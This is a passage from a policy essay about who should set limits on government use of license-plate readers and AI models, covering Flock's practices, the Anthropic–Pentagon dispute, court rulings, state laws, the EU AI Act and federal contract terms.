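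OpenAI writes that it should not supply powerful systems where nobody suitable can oversee them, but that its own visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings. In those settings, government overseers would do most of the checking, with help from audit logs and similar tools. This is sensible if those overseers exist and have access, but it means that the government holds the limit instead of the developer.

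Another gap arises when agencies get a model through an integrator. Claude reached classified users through Palantir, so Anthropic's direct customer was another company. Anthropic applies its policy to people who use Claude through resellers or products that include it, and can limit or end access for those who break the policy. In practice, Anthropic may know the integrator's account but little about the officer using Claude. OpenAI requires prior approval for platforms that give others direct access to its models, but not for an application merely because a model powers one of its features. Police use would still need approval as law enforcement use, if the integrator told OpenAI that its customers were police.

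Ending the contract is the most drastic of the four, and developers rarely do it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Flock CEO* that, as of October 2026, Flock had never dropped a customer over abuse of its cameras. Langley said on stage that Flock would "fire" a customer that knowingly broke the law, but he described the usual case as two officers caught out of fifty. His reluctance is understandable, because cutting off the department would also hurt the other 48 officers and the people whose stolen cars they are looking for. But few customers will fear a penalty that the company has never imposed.

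### Two customers cut off

Developers have occasionally withdrawn a product from a government customer. In August 2025, the *Guardian*, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site *Local Call*, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence agency, was keeping a vast store of recorded Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defense ministry.

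Microsoft owned the servers, yet it learned of the alleged surveillance from journalists. Because it had promised customers privacy, its investigators did not open the stored files. They read Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, emails and messages with staff, which supported parts of the story, including the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked the *Guardian*, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access. An earlier review, published in May 2025, found no evidence that the ministry used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza.

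The cut-off was narrow, and Microsoft kept its other work with the ministry, including cybersecurity. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. If so, the cut-off kept Microsoft's servers out of the program but did not end the program.

The other case involved Cellebrite, an Israeli company that sells police tools for unlocking phones and copying their contents. Its tools are not language models, but it faced the same choice. In December 2024 Amnesty International's *A Digital Prison* described how Serbian authorities had used Cellebrite's products on the phones of a journalist and activists, in some cases before installing spyware. Amnesty's technicians had found the evidence by examining the phones. Cellebrite investigated and announced in February 2025 that it had stopped "the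 relevant customers" from using its products, without naming them. Days later Amnesty reported that police had used Cellebrite's tool on a student protester's phone on December 25, after the first report came out.

Both companies acted only after outsiders had uncovered the misuse. Amnesty could do so because the victims still had their phones, and the *Guardian* because insiders talked. A person named in a classified intelligence summary has no phone to hand over and may never find out. A developer that hosts its own model and monitors it for abuse can detect some misuse itself. Anthropic reports having seen state media outlets and government propaganda offices use Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. A developer can't detect misuse this way when the model runs on servers it can't monitor.

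### Langley's change of mind

For years Flock's chief executive, Langley, argued for leaving such choices to the customer. When the television station 9News asked him about controlling how police use Flock's data, he said he did not think that was his job, according to Notebookcheck. He took the same position in a June 2025 statement.

By August 2026 he had partly abandoned this position. He told the BBC that his view had historically been "I don't know if I should be making these decisions", and gave data retention as an example. But he now agreed with the ACLU and the EFF that police should need a case number to search, saying "I think it should be required." *Too Little, Too Late* (2026), a post on the EFF's Deeplinks blog, quotes the interview.

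In an interview quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, he said Flock had offered its safeguards as options and hoped that state and local lawmakers would make them compulsory. Because they "haven't," he said, the company would act first. Other pressures probably mattered too. Towns were already canceling contracts, and roughly a week before the announcement the *Washington Post* had published its count of 50 or more officers facing accusations or charges over improper plate searches.

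The change is also smaller than it sounds. Customers still decide whom to share data with, and they can keep their records for up to a year if an elected official or governing body approves. Compulsory case numbers and automatic checks mostly enforce rules departments already say they have, since hardly any chief would defend letting an officer look up an ex-wife. Anthropic's ban on tracking people, by contrast, blocks work that an agency wants done and that may be legal, so a developer needs a much better justification for that kind of limit.

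### An unelected veto

The Trump administration attacked Anthropic's limits on this ground. When the company refused to drop its two red lines, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, President Trump accused it of trying to make the military obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, wanted the companies to allow every lawful use. Their objection was essentially Langley's old argument that a company nobody elected should not make public policy.

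OpenAI concedes much of this. It writes that it "is not elected and is not a government oversight body" and that a small group of private actors should not decide how governments use AI. In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it would help public oversight bodies get the tools and expertise they need. It still keeps its own list of uses that it will not support.

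The usual reply is that refusing to sell something is different from forbidding it. Anthropic's red lines did not change the law, and the Pentagon was free to use another supplier or build its own model. This argument is persuasive when there are several good suppliers, but it was less so in early 2026, when, by Urwin's account, Claude was the only model the Pentagon could use for classified work. A sole supplier's refusal is close to a veto, at least until a competitor is ready. Michael's side also complained that case-by-case approval would be slow and could end in rejection.

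A stronger reply applies to surveillance. Courts and legislatures can take years to decide whether a new use of data is legal, and until they do, "lawful" can mean only that nobody has ruled on it. If a developer refuses to support the use during that time, elected officials can still settle the question later, but surveillance that has already happened cannot be undone. This argument supports only a temporary limit, because it no longer applies once a legislature has considered and approved the use.

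The other main objection is that limits achieve nothing if an agency can switch to a rival that sells without them. Urwin reports that OpenAI announced its classified deal within hours of Trump's order to stop using Claude, and that OpenAI, Google and xAI had already agreed to lift their guardrails for unclassified government work. Unit 8200's reported plan to move to Amazon also supports this objection.

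But a developer's refusal can still affect the terms other suppliers agree to. OpenAI's deal listed the same two red lines as Anthropic's, plus a third on automated high-stakes decisions, and OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company. Whether those lines are as firm as Anthropic's depends on the contract, but OpenAI would have had little reason to advertise them if it had felt no pressure from Anthropic's example. Switching suppliers also takes an agency time and money, even if it succeeds. Some employees and executives also do not want to help with a use they think is wrong, even if someone else will.

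A developer's limits are easy to reverse, too. Google removed its pledges with a blog post and a revised web page, and the EFF asked what would stop Flock from undoing its reforms. The law could make such limits harder to drop. Max Isaacs, who directs technology law and policy at New York University's Policing Project, welcomed Flock's compulsory case numbers but told the *Post* that the law should require them, calling it "completely backward that we are relying on this one company."

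## The case for limits set by legislatures and courts

The Institute for Justice, the ACLU and the EFF want the law to do more than require case numbers. They argue that neither the agency nor the developer should set the limits, because both gain from wide use. Police can solve more cases with more cameras and longer records, and a bigger network makes Flock's product more valuable, while the drivers in the records are not parties to the contract.

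Outsiders may struggle even to learn what the contract allows. In March 2026 a resident of Williamsburg, Virginia, asked the campus police at the College of William & Mary how they shared their Flock data. The chief, Don Butler, forwarded the question to Flock, and a company vice president sent back talking points with scripted answers for Butler to paste into a memo. The talking points did not directly address the question, according to *Inside Virginia's city halls, concerns, confusion rise with Flock surveillance protests* (Falayi, 2026). A college spokesperson called the exchange standard and said the police sometimes rely on Flock's specialized knowledge.

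### Warrants, deletion or removal

The critics want different laws. The Institute for Justice wants police to get a warrant before they search a plate-reader database. To get one, an officer must show a judge probable cause, meaning good reason to think the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The ACLU also argues for warrants, but it has long promoted New Hampshire's law, which makes police delete most plate records within three minutes, as a model for other states. Local campaigners often want the cameras taken down. The Policing Project's request is more modest. Its *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* urges an appeals court to hold that the city's plate-reader program is a search. That ruling would subject the program to constitutional scrutiny but leave open what police must do to satisfy it.

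A warrant rule limits who may look at the records but leaves them in place. Deletion stops everyone from searching them, including an officer who would lie about the reason, but it also destroys leads in crimes that victims report late.

Support for the lawsuits crosses the usual political lines. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, has backed the same plaintiffs as the ACLU.

### When a photograph becomes a search

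The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches. Since 1967 the Supreme Court has mostly asked whether the government intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Police usually need a warrant for such an intrusion.

The obvious argument that plate readers don't conduct a search is that everyone can see a license plate. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court held that drivers on public roads have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements from one place to another. But it left open whether "dragnet-type law enforcement practices" might need a different rule.

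The critics drew their argument from later cases. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had tracked a car by GPS for four weeks. The majority ruled against them on the narrow ground that officers had physically attached the device, but five justices wrote or joined opinions saying that long-term tracking itself invades privacy. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the court required a warrant for a week or more of records showing which cell towers a suspect's phone had used. It reasoned that people expect privacy in the whole of their physical movements, even though strangers can see each separate trip.

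The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, applied this in 2021 to planes that photographed Baltimore. It ruled that the police had carried out a search because the images let them retrace the movements of anyone who had been outdoors. Opponents of plate readers say a large enough network of cameras does the same to drivers. Flock replies in *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* (2025) that its cameras take still images at fixed points and do not keep a continuous log of anyone's location.

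Both sides therefore accept that the total matters, and disagree about whether the cameras have reached it.

### The lawsuit against Norfolk

Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, two Norfolk-area residents represented by the Institute for Justice, sued the city in October 2024, asking a court to declare the warrantless program unconstitutional. Norfolk's police had never searched for either plate, and the city argued that the plaintiffs had suffered no injury and so could not sue.

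In *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*, Judge Mark Davis of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ruled for the city on January 27, 2026, but he found that photographing the plaintiffs' cars and storing the pictures gave them enough at stake to sue. That finding helps the critics, since few drivers could ever prove that an officer had looked them up.

Davis then assessed how much the cameras recorded. Norfolk has 176 of them in 75 clusters, spread over 66 square miles. Over four and a half months in early 2025, they photographed one plaintiff's car about 475 times and the other's about 325 times. In a typical 21-day period, which is how long the city keeps its records, that came to two or three complete plate readings a day. On days with several sightings, the readings were on average 2.5 to 3.5 miles and 45 to 50 minutes apart. By comparison, the phone records in *Carpenter*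 averaged 101 location points a day.

He concluded that the cameras did not capture the whole of anyone's movements. They rarely showed where a trip began, where it ended or where the driver stopped, although both plaintiffs' vehicles were among the 5 percent that the system recorded most. Davis compared the system with the Baltimore planes by imagining a sheet of black paper with 75 holes punched in it, laid over each aerial photograph.

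The plaintiffs argued that police could fill the gaps with other evidence, such as doorbell cameras. Davis answered that the more ordinary police work it takes to rebuild a route, the less the cameras can be said to have tracked it. He accepted that plate readers could become too intrusive at some point, but for Norfolk his answer was "not today." According to a footnote, the case might come to resemble the GPS tracking in *Jones* if the city had cameras at one street corner after another.

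Under the ruling, a city passes the test if its camera coverage has enough gaps, which gives it an awkward incentive to keep some. But nobody has said how many gaps are enough, so a police department that adds cameras one contract at a time cannot know when its coverage no longer passes.

The plaintiffs appealed to the Fourth Circuit, where the Institute for Justice filed its *Opening Brief of Appellants* (2026) on April 13. A week later, EFF and ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) challenged how Davis had counted, arguing that even a "local" system is part of a vast network that moves data between jurisdictions and private companies. Norfolk's police can also see 43 Flock cameras that other owners run inside the city, and Virginia departments may share data with one another. A commuter who drives through three cities leaves a fuller trail than 75 clusters suggest. But the Norfolk police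 share their own data only within Virginia, so the national network matters less there than in most places. The appeal was still pending in October 2026.

### Judges disagree after *Chatrie*

In June 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about police asking technology companies which phones were near a crime. A majority found that the Fourth Amendment limits police searches of this kind of location history. On October 1 Sara Hill, a federal judge in Oklahoma, relied on that decision to throw out evidence from license plate readers.

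A Tulsa County deputy, Freddie Alaniz, saw Melisa Kyle's car change lanes without signaling. Because it had a California plate, he searched Flock's national database, which returned more than 50 sightings in several states over a month. He pulled Kyle over, asked about the trips, searched the car and found a large quantity of methamphetamine. Judge Hill ruled that Alaniz had needed a warrant for the Flock search. The ruling does not bind other judges, but the law professor Andrew Ferguson described it as the first to require a warrant for some plate-reader searches (Smalley, 2026, *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence*).

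Fifty sightings in a month is fewer than two a day, a lower rate than Norfolk's cameras recorded for Schmidt or Arrington. The judges differed because Davis asked whether one city's cameras could reconstruct a person's life, while Hill considered an actual search, which covered a month and crossed state lines, and a system that records everyone in advance for police to use whenever convenient.

Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, rejected her reasoning in November. A defendant accused of transporting a minor across state lines for sex had cited it to try to get evidence excluded. According to Sanders (2026), in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*, Lewis wrote that the database gives only "a snapshot of the suspect's location" and that courts may not speculate about what Flock might do in future. Flock says the overwhelming weight of authority is on its side. That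 was plainly true before *Chatrie*, since Davis cited a 2025 New York ruling that found nearly every court had reached the same result. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, sees the latest federal and state cases as a sign that the cameras are unconstitutional, but the disagreement between two trial judges leaves that question unsettled.

Appeals courts may set limits on how police use license plate readers. In Ohio, police investigating robberies around Cleveland knew the make, model and color of the robber's car but not its plate. They searched two plate-reader databases for cars of that description and found that Lawrence Sturdivant's car had been near the robberies. The trial judge said the case raised "a close and difficult constitutional question" but admitted the evidence. On November 9, 2026, the EFF and the ACLU asked the Sixth Circuit, the federal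 appeals court that covers Ohio, to hold that such tracking is a search (Crocker, 2026, *We're Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches*). The federal appeals court in Chicago also has a case about Illinois's license plate cameras (Bilyk, 2026, *Chicago appeals court to weigh in on fate of IL license plate*).

Even a clear win in court would have limits, because courts mostly enforce the Fourth Amendment by excluding evidence from trial. That helps defendants like Kyle, but it doesn't deter an officer who looks up a former girlfriend with no trial in mind. A statute with penalties is more useful against that kind of abuse.

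### Four state laws on plate readers

Virginia's license plate reader statute, which took effect on July 1, 2025, is one of the more detailed. According to a summary by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, police must delete plate data after 21 days and may not share it with agencies outside the state. They may use it to investigate a crime they reasonably suspect someone has committed, to find missing or endangered people, or to follow up an alert on a listed vehicle. The law also sets up an audit procedure and makes willful misuse a misdemeanor. Reasonable suspicion is a lower standard than probable cause, and the officer decides whether it exists without a judge reviewing the request.

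The law required Norfolk to stop keeping data for 30 days and to share it less widely. It also helped the city win in court. Davis wrote that courts must not simply defer to legislatures, but he treated the statute as some evidence that the public accepts plate readers used within its limits. A good privacy law can therefore weaken the constitutional case for a stricter rule.

The 21-day limit does not apply to data that an officer has already downloaded. The Institute for Justice points to reports of agencies across Virginia breaking the law and to understaffed auditors in Norfolk.

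California's 2015 law bars agencies from sharing plate-reader data out of state, requires each agency to publish a policy on plate readers, and lets people harmed by a violation sue. But it sets no retention limit for local police, and in October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have set a 60-day limit for most records. San Jose fired an officer for searching for a woman who had accused his cousin of domestic violence and telling the cousin where she had been. Prosecutors did not charge him, partly because the state's criminal law on unauthorized searches does not cover plate-reader data, according to Lartey (2026), in *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech*. The attorney general has gone to court to stop El Cajon from sharing its data illegally. Enforcing a rule against sharing evidently requires someone willing to sue a police department, unless the software makes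 sharing impossible.

Missouri's rules come from an executive order that Governor Mike Kehoe issued on September 30, 2026. It requires officers to state a "legitimate purpose" for a search, agencies to audit searches every month, and police to delete records within 30 days unless they belong to an active investigation. "Legitimate purpose" leaves officers far more discretion than Virginia's list does. An order is also easier to undo than a statute, and Kehoe has asked lawmakers to turn this one into law, with serious consequences for people who break it.

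New Hampshire's law is the strictest. Police may check passing plates against a list of wanted vehicles, but they must destroy the record within three minutes unless the check produces a result such as an arrest or the discovery of a missing person's car. Officers can still catch a stolen car as it drives by, but they cannot look up where a car was last Tuesday.

In autumn 2026, Wyoming lawmakers considered a bill with the same three-minute limit, which would also bar the cameras from recording anything except the plate. Under that rule, the Cleveland police could not have searched for a make, model and color.

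### Cancellations and Congress

For a city council, ending the contract is simpler than writing rules. Tokson counted more than 80 cities in November 2026 that had canceled plate-reader contracts or declined to renew them, and the number has been rising. Mountain View's police turned off their cameras in early February, after the city learned of the access described in its January statement. Later that month, Santa Clara County moved to stop using Flock's cameras in several cities. In Virginia, Falayi found residents objecting in places as different as Fairfax County and the small town of Elkton, and some elected leaders had begun to listen.

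Cancelling a contract affects only the cameras the city pays for. Shopping malls and home-improvement chains run their own Flock cameras and share the data with police, as with the 43 outside cameras in Norfolk. A council that ends one contract can also still buy from another supplier. A ban that covered police access to private cameras would require an ordinance or a state law.

Congress has not passed a national rule on how long police may keep plate data or who may search it. Its most relevant recent bills dealt with location data in general and were not written for cameras that police departments run themselves. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have stopped police from buying data from brokers when they would otherwise need a court order to get it. It passed the House in April 2024 and died in the Senate. The broader Government Surveillance Reform Act, which Senators Ron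 Wyden and Mike Lee introduced in 2023, did not get a vote.

### The EU's split between provider and deployer

American law on these systems mostly regulates one technology at a time. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead divides duties between the company that supplies an AI system (the provider) and the organization that uses it (the deployer). Most of these duties apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in policing, migration and public benefits, such as software that profiles people during a criminal investigation. A camera that only reads license plates is probably not classed as high-risk.

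The provider of a high-risk system must assess its risks, test its accuracy, build in logging and a way for people to oversee it, write instructions, and complete a formal check that it meets the rules before selling it. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs for at least six months. Public bodies must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

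An agency that alters a system can take on the provider's duties under Article 25. This happens in three situations:

- The agency puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, unless a contract allocates the duties differently.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system. The Act defines this as a change the provider did not foresee in its original assessment, and which affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.
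- It takes a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, and puts it to a high-risk use.

The last of these matters most for language models. Suppose a police force buys a general chatbot to summarize documents, then writes a system prompt telling it to judge which witnesses are reliable. Evaluating the reliability of evidence is on the high-risk list, so the force becomes a provider and takes on a provider's obligations. The original company must then cooperate and hand over technical information, unless it had clearly said that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

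Ordinary configuration does not trigger any of this. An agency remains a deployer if it chooses settings within the range that the provider's assessment covered. The developer therefore still sets many of the limits through the options it offers, but it has to document those options, and regulators can inspect them, which Mountain View's police could not do.

The Act's weak point for now is that its high-risk duties have been delayed. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), they now start on December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as policing, and on August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The original text gave public authorities' existing systems until August 2030. The Act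 also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so it would not have applied to a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

### Germany's ruling on police data analysis

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has gone into more detail on what a legislature must decide for itself. Its judgment of February 16, 2023, concerned laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg that let police link separate databases and analyze them by computer. Hesse already did this with hessenDATA, a platform built on Palantir's software. Hamburg had not yet used its power. The complainants, supported by the Society for Civil Rights (GFF), argued that almost anyone could be included in such an analysis, even witnesses and crime victims.

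The court held that linking data collected for different purposes interferes with a person's right to control their own information, because the analysis can produce new knowledge and even something close to a full profile. It did not ban the software. How serious the interference is depends on which data go in and which methods the police may use on them. A simple search across a few databases is a mild interference, while a self-learning system that looks for patterns in everything the police hold, including data on bystanders, is a severe one.

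The legal threshold must rise with the intrusiveness of the analysis. Police may use the most intrusive kinds only to protect especially weighty interests, such as life or liberty, and only where facts point to a sufficiently specific danger. If lawmakers want a lower threshold, they must limit the data and methods in the statute. They must make the basic choices themselves but may leave technical details to the authorities, which must then write down and publish their own rules.

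The court ruled against both the Hamburg and Hesse laws because they allowed analysis in "justified individual cases" to prevent serious crimes, with almost no limit on the data or methods used. It struck down Hamburg's provision and let Hesse keep using its own, under restrictions, until the end of September 2023.

Hesse's parliament passed a revised law that summer, so the police kept their platform. Bavaria adopted a law for its own Palantir system in 2024. In Baden-Württemberg, the police signed a contract with Palantir in 2025 before the state had any law permitting the analysis, and the parliament passed one that November. The GFF has since filed new complaints, including one against Bavaria's law in 2025. The ruling arguably changed the terms of police data analysis more than its extent, but state parliaments have had to debate and write down which data the police may combine. ICE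 used Medicaid records in the ELITE app without any comparable vote.

### Slow law, uneven law and urgent searches

Legal limits take longer to set than a developer's own limits. The robberies in *Carpenter* took place in 2010 and 2011, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2018. Schmidt and Arrington were still waiting for an appeal decision two years after they sued, whereas Flock shortened its default retention period with one announcement. This delay is a reason to welcome a developer's limits in the meantime, even if they are easy to reverse.

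A more serious objection is that the limits vary from place to place. A federal judge in Oklahoma and another in Alabama read the same constitutional amendment in opposite ways within two months. Records that New Hampshire would destroy in three minutes can remain on file for weeks or months elsewhere. Defenders of state lawmaking, including Davis, see this variation as an advantage because states can experiment and copy what works, but it leaves drivers worse off in states that have not started. Only Congress or the Supreme Court could set a minimum standard for the whole country.

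Police worry that the minutes spent finding a judge may matter when, for example, someone has abducted a child. The law already deals with most such cases by letting officers search without a warrant in an emergency, an exception that *Carpenter* expressly preserved for fleeing suspects and people in imminent danger. Warrants have also become faster. In a 2013 case on blood tests for drunk drivers, the Supreme Court described judges in one Kansas county who had approved emailed requests in under 15 minutes. And a warrant rule for historical searches need not affect live alerts on a stolen or wanted car, where speed matters most.

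The Cleveland robberies show a harder problem because the police had no suspect or plate until they ran the search. A warrant rule might have prevented that search, because an officer with only a description of a car may lack probable cause to look through everyone's records. Experts told Smalley that the technology would be significantly less valuable to police if they needed a warrant for extended location histories. How much value they would lose is uncertain, since the evidence that plate readers reduce crime is disputed. Tokson notes studies suggesting that they cut car theft, while the Institute for Justice has argued that the question remains unsettled.

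Lawmakers could base the warrant requirement on how much time a search covers. Police might search the hour around each robbery without a warrant, but need one to look up a month of a named person's travel, as Alaniz did after a lane change. The Supreme Court has left room for such a rule. It held in *Carpenter* that accessing seven days of phone records was a search, but declined to say whether accessing a shorter period would be.

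## What the contracts say about who is responsible

Until a legislature or a court sets a rule, the contract between an agency and a developer largely determines each side's duties. A contract is also better evidence than an interview of who has accepted a duty, because the other side can sue over a broken promise. Flock's contracts leave most of the responsibility for misuse with the city that buys the cameras. The federal government has more bargaining power than a city, and during 2026 it wrote three versions of its own standard terms for language models. The versions differ on whether a developer's usage policy can stop an agency from using a model for a legal purpose.

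### Flock's agreement with Dunwoody

Dunwoody is the Georgia city whose cameras were included in millions of searches. A 2026 version of Flock's *Master Services Agreement* with the city allows it to use the system only for a "Permitted Purpose", meaning a legitimate public safety or business purpose, "to the extent permitted by law", such as investigating crime or preventing commercial harm.

This definition rules out very little police work. An officer who helps federal agents find undocumented immigrants has a permitted purpose if the state allows that help, and so does an officer who investigates shoplifting for a hardware chain. In practice the definition works much like the lawful-use terms that some AI companies have accepted, because the law sets the outer limit in both. The word "legitimate" might add a further limit, but the agreement doesn't define it.

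The city is responsible for everything its users do, or fail to do, in the system, and for what its officers later do with information they took from it. It decides who gets a login and must obtain reasonable assurances that those people will follow the terms. It must end a user's access if that person leaves the job, breaks any term of the agreement, or is arrested for, indicted for or convicted of a felony.

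Dunwoody's agreement with Flock forbids using the system to harass anyone or break the law, but it doesn't require either party to look for such misuse. If an officer looked up a former girlfriend's car every week, the city would have to cut off the officer's login once someone noticed. However, the access terms don't require the city to read its logs. Flock agrees to monitor the service to improve "performance and functionality", not to detect misuse, and the agreement doesn't oblige it to keep its tool for detecting abnormal searches.

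The agreement is even less useful when the officer works for another city. Its "authorized end users" are the city's own employees, agents and contractors. The Houston police who searched Dunwoody's cameras are Houston's users, and they answer to Flock under Houston's contract. If a Houston officer misused a Dunwoody record, Dunwoody's agreement would give it no claim against Houston, because Houston never signed it. Cities that share data could sign agreements with each other, but turning on sharing in Flock's settings does not create one.

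The contract gives Flock broad power to act against misuse. Flock may restrict or end one officer's access if it reasonably decides that the access harms Flock or any of its customers. If the city or an officer breaks the rules on use, Flock may temporarily suspend either one, and the city gets no refund or extra time. Flock can also terminate the agreement on written notice if the city violates the law. Langley's earlier statement that controlling police use was not his job is therefore only half true of this contract, because Flock reserves the authority to control that use but accepts no duty to do so.

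### Who owns the data and who pays

Flock often says that its customers own all of their data, and the agreement gives Dunwoody "sole and exclusive ownership" of what the cameras record and what its officers type in. But the agreement also defines Flock's property to include any outputs, analyses, reports or other results the service generates. The city therefore owns the photographs of a car, but a report that links them into a pattern seems to belong to Flock. The agreement grants no right to download or keep copies of such results. Read literally, this would stop a detective from putting a report in a case file, which neither side is likely to have intended.

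The agreement caps Flock's liability at whatever the city paid it in the 12 months before the claim, and it excludes indirect losses. Suppose a city pays $100,000 a year and Flock opens the city's records to agencies across the country without permission, as Mountain View says happened there. Under Dunwoody's terms, that would count as a security incident. Flock would have to notify the city within 72 hours and, if its own breach was the cause, pay the city's reasonable costs for the investigation, any legally required notices and any regulatory penalties. The cap still applies to those costs, so the city could recover no more than $100,000.

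Claims by outsiders, such as drivers who sue over the exposure, are different. Flock must defend the city against these claims and pay for them without a cap if Flock's breach of the agreement caused the incident or if Flock violated a data-protection law. This puts the risk of Flock's own mistakes largely on Flock. But if a city's own officer uses an ordinary login to stalk someone, the city is responsible for the officer and has no claim on Flock.

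### What changed between 2025 and 2026

Flock Safety's *End-User License Agreement (Insight Omnia Co-Op)*, dated July 22, 2025, is a standard form for customers who buy through a purchasing cooperative. Dunwoody's agreement has clauses that must have been negotiated, such as one that requires the city manager's approval. Some of the differences between the two may therefore reflect what Dunwoody asked for, and other customers may not have the same terms.

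| Subject | Standard form, July 2025 | Dunwoody's agreement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purpose | Legitimate public safety or business purposes that the law permits | Almost the same words |
| Training software on the city's data | Flock may do it once it has anonymized the data | Flock needs the city manager's written approval |
| Flock giving records to authorities | If the law requires it, or if Flock believes in good faith that it is reasonably necessary for legal process, security or an emergency, among other reasons | If the law requires it, or if a government agency asks in order to address a risk of imminent harm |
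| Federal access | No specific control | One switch turns off all federal sharing, and defaults may not override it |
| Changes by Flock | Flock may upgrade the platform as it sees fit, without materially changing the terms | Flock may not remove or weaken listed controls without the city's consent |

The permitted purpose and the customer's responsibility for its users have barely changed. The changes mostly limit what Flock may do with the city's data and stop it from altering certain settings. The rule about defaults appears to respond directly to Mountain View's complaint.

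Each of the new controls has a gap. The federal switch covers federal agencies and federal users, but a local officer can run a search for a federal agent who phones to ask, and the software would record only a local search. The clause on case numbers is headed "Mandatory", but it only requires Flock to maintain a feature that lets Dunwoody make them compulsory, and only for searches by Dunwoody's own staff. Another clause tells Flock to mask case numbers and investigators' notes in network audit reports where that is reasonably necessary to answer public records requests without harming an investigation. Police have good reasons to keep those fields private, but a resident would need them to check whether a search was proper. The ban on training also has an exception. If the city orders a new Flock product, the order counts as consent to some further use of its data in connection with that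 product, and it is unclear from the wording whether that includes training.

Dunwoody agreed that its purchase did not depend on any spoken or written comments by Flock about future features. If Flock dropped its announced plan to require a case number from every police customer, Dunwoody could not sue on the basis of the announcement alone. However, removing any of the controls listed in the agreement without the city's consent is a material breach. The agreement also fixes Flock's online terms as they stood when it took effect, so Flock cannot change the deal by editing a web page. These provisions partly protect Dunwoody against a developer reversing its own limits at will, but only Dunwoody can enforce them, and any other city that wants the same protection has to bargain for it.

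### What the White House told agencies to put in contracts

Federal agencies start from a stronger position because the White House tells all of them to ask for similar things. Its Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets purchasing policy in memoranda. These bind agencies, but they apply to companies only through the contracts that agencies sign.

The Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, directed agencies to include certain terms in AI contracts, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*. Among other things, agencies have to stop vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without consent, settle who holds which rights in the data and software, avoid becoming dependent on one supplier, and keep monitoring a system's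 performance after they buy it.

M-26-04, the December 2025 memo on truthful and ideologically neutral output, adds that before buying a language model, an agency should obtain at least the vendor's acceptable use policy, documentation of the model, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad output. An agency that does this should know which uses the vendor prohibits before it signs. Neither memo was written to settle what happens when an agency wants a prohibited use anyway, and that question fell to the General Services Administration (GSA).

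### The March draft

GSA buys goods and services for the whole federal government. Much of this buying goes through its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of standing contracts from which agencies place orders. A clause that GSA adds to the Schedule can therefore cover many agencies without each of them negotiating it.

On March 6, 2026, GSA proposed such a clause for AI, numbered GSAR 552.239-7001 under the agency's acquisition regulation. The law firm Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes, as background to the draft, the government's order to stop using Anthropic's products, which came after the company refused a Pentagon demand to use its model for "all lawful purposes".

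GSA's draft applied a similar principle to civilian purchases. It would have given the government a license to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract, a grant that Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) calls sweeping. It would also have barred systems from refusing a request because of the contractor's discretionary policies, meaning rules the company chose and no law requires. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) explains that the draft would have overridden any conflicting standard terms from the seller, including its terms of sale and service.

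Together, these provisions would have written the case for letting the agency decide into the contract. They would have made nearly every usage policy described earlier unenforceable against a federal buyer wherever the law allowed the use. OpenAI's approval process for police work and Anthropic's ban on tracking, for example, are policies the companies chose.

GSA's draft *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions* also defined government data as everything the government put into the system and everything the system produced in response, including logs and metadata. Flock's agreement with Dunwoody treats the system's results in nearly the opposite way. The terms differ mainly because GSA drafted its own, while Dunwoody had to start from Flock's.

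The strongest practical objection to the refusal ban is that contractors often cannot comply with it. Many contractors on the Schedule are integrators that resell someone else's model. An integrator can rewrite its own instructions to the model and perhaps ask the developer to relax a filter, but it usually can't retrain the model to remove a trained refusal. It also isn't always possible to tell why a model refused. A model may decline to rank suspects because its developer disapproves of the practice, or because the evidence is too thin to support a ranking. Only the first reason is a discretionary policy, but the refusal could be worded identically in both cases.

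GSA gave companies until March 20 to comment, then extended the deadline to April 3 and left the clause out of its planned Schedule update.

### The June draft

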